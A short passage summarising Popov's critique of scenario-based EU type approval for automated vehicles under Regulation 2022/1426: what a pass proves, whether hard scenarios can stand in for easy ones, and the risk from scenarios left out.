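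European type approval already uses scenarios, which manufacturers run on the road, on a proving ground or in a simulator under EU Regulation 2022/1426, as Popov describes it. Popov finds it unclear what safety claim a pass supports or with how much confidence, and sees no justification for assuming that a car that handles the difficult scenarios needs no testing in the easy ones. Popov would combine road driving, proving grounds and simulators, but knows of no work on how to estimate the risk from difficult scenarios that nobody thought to include.
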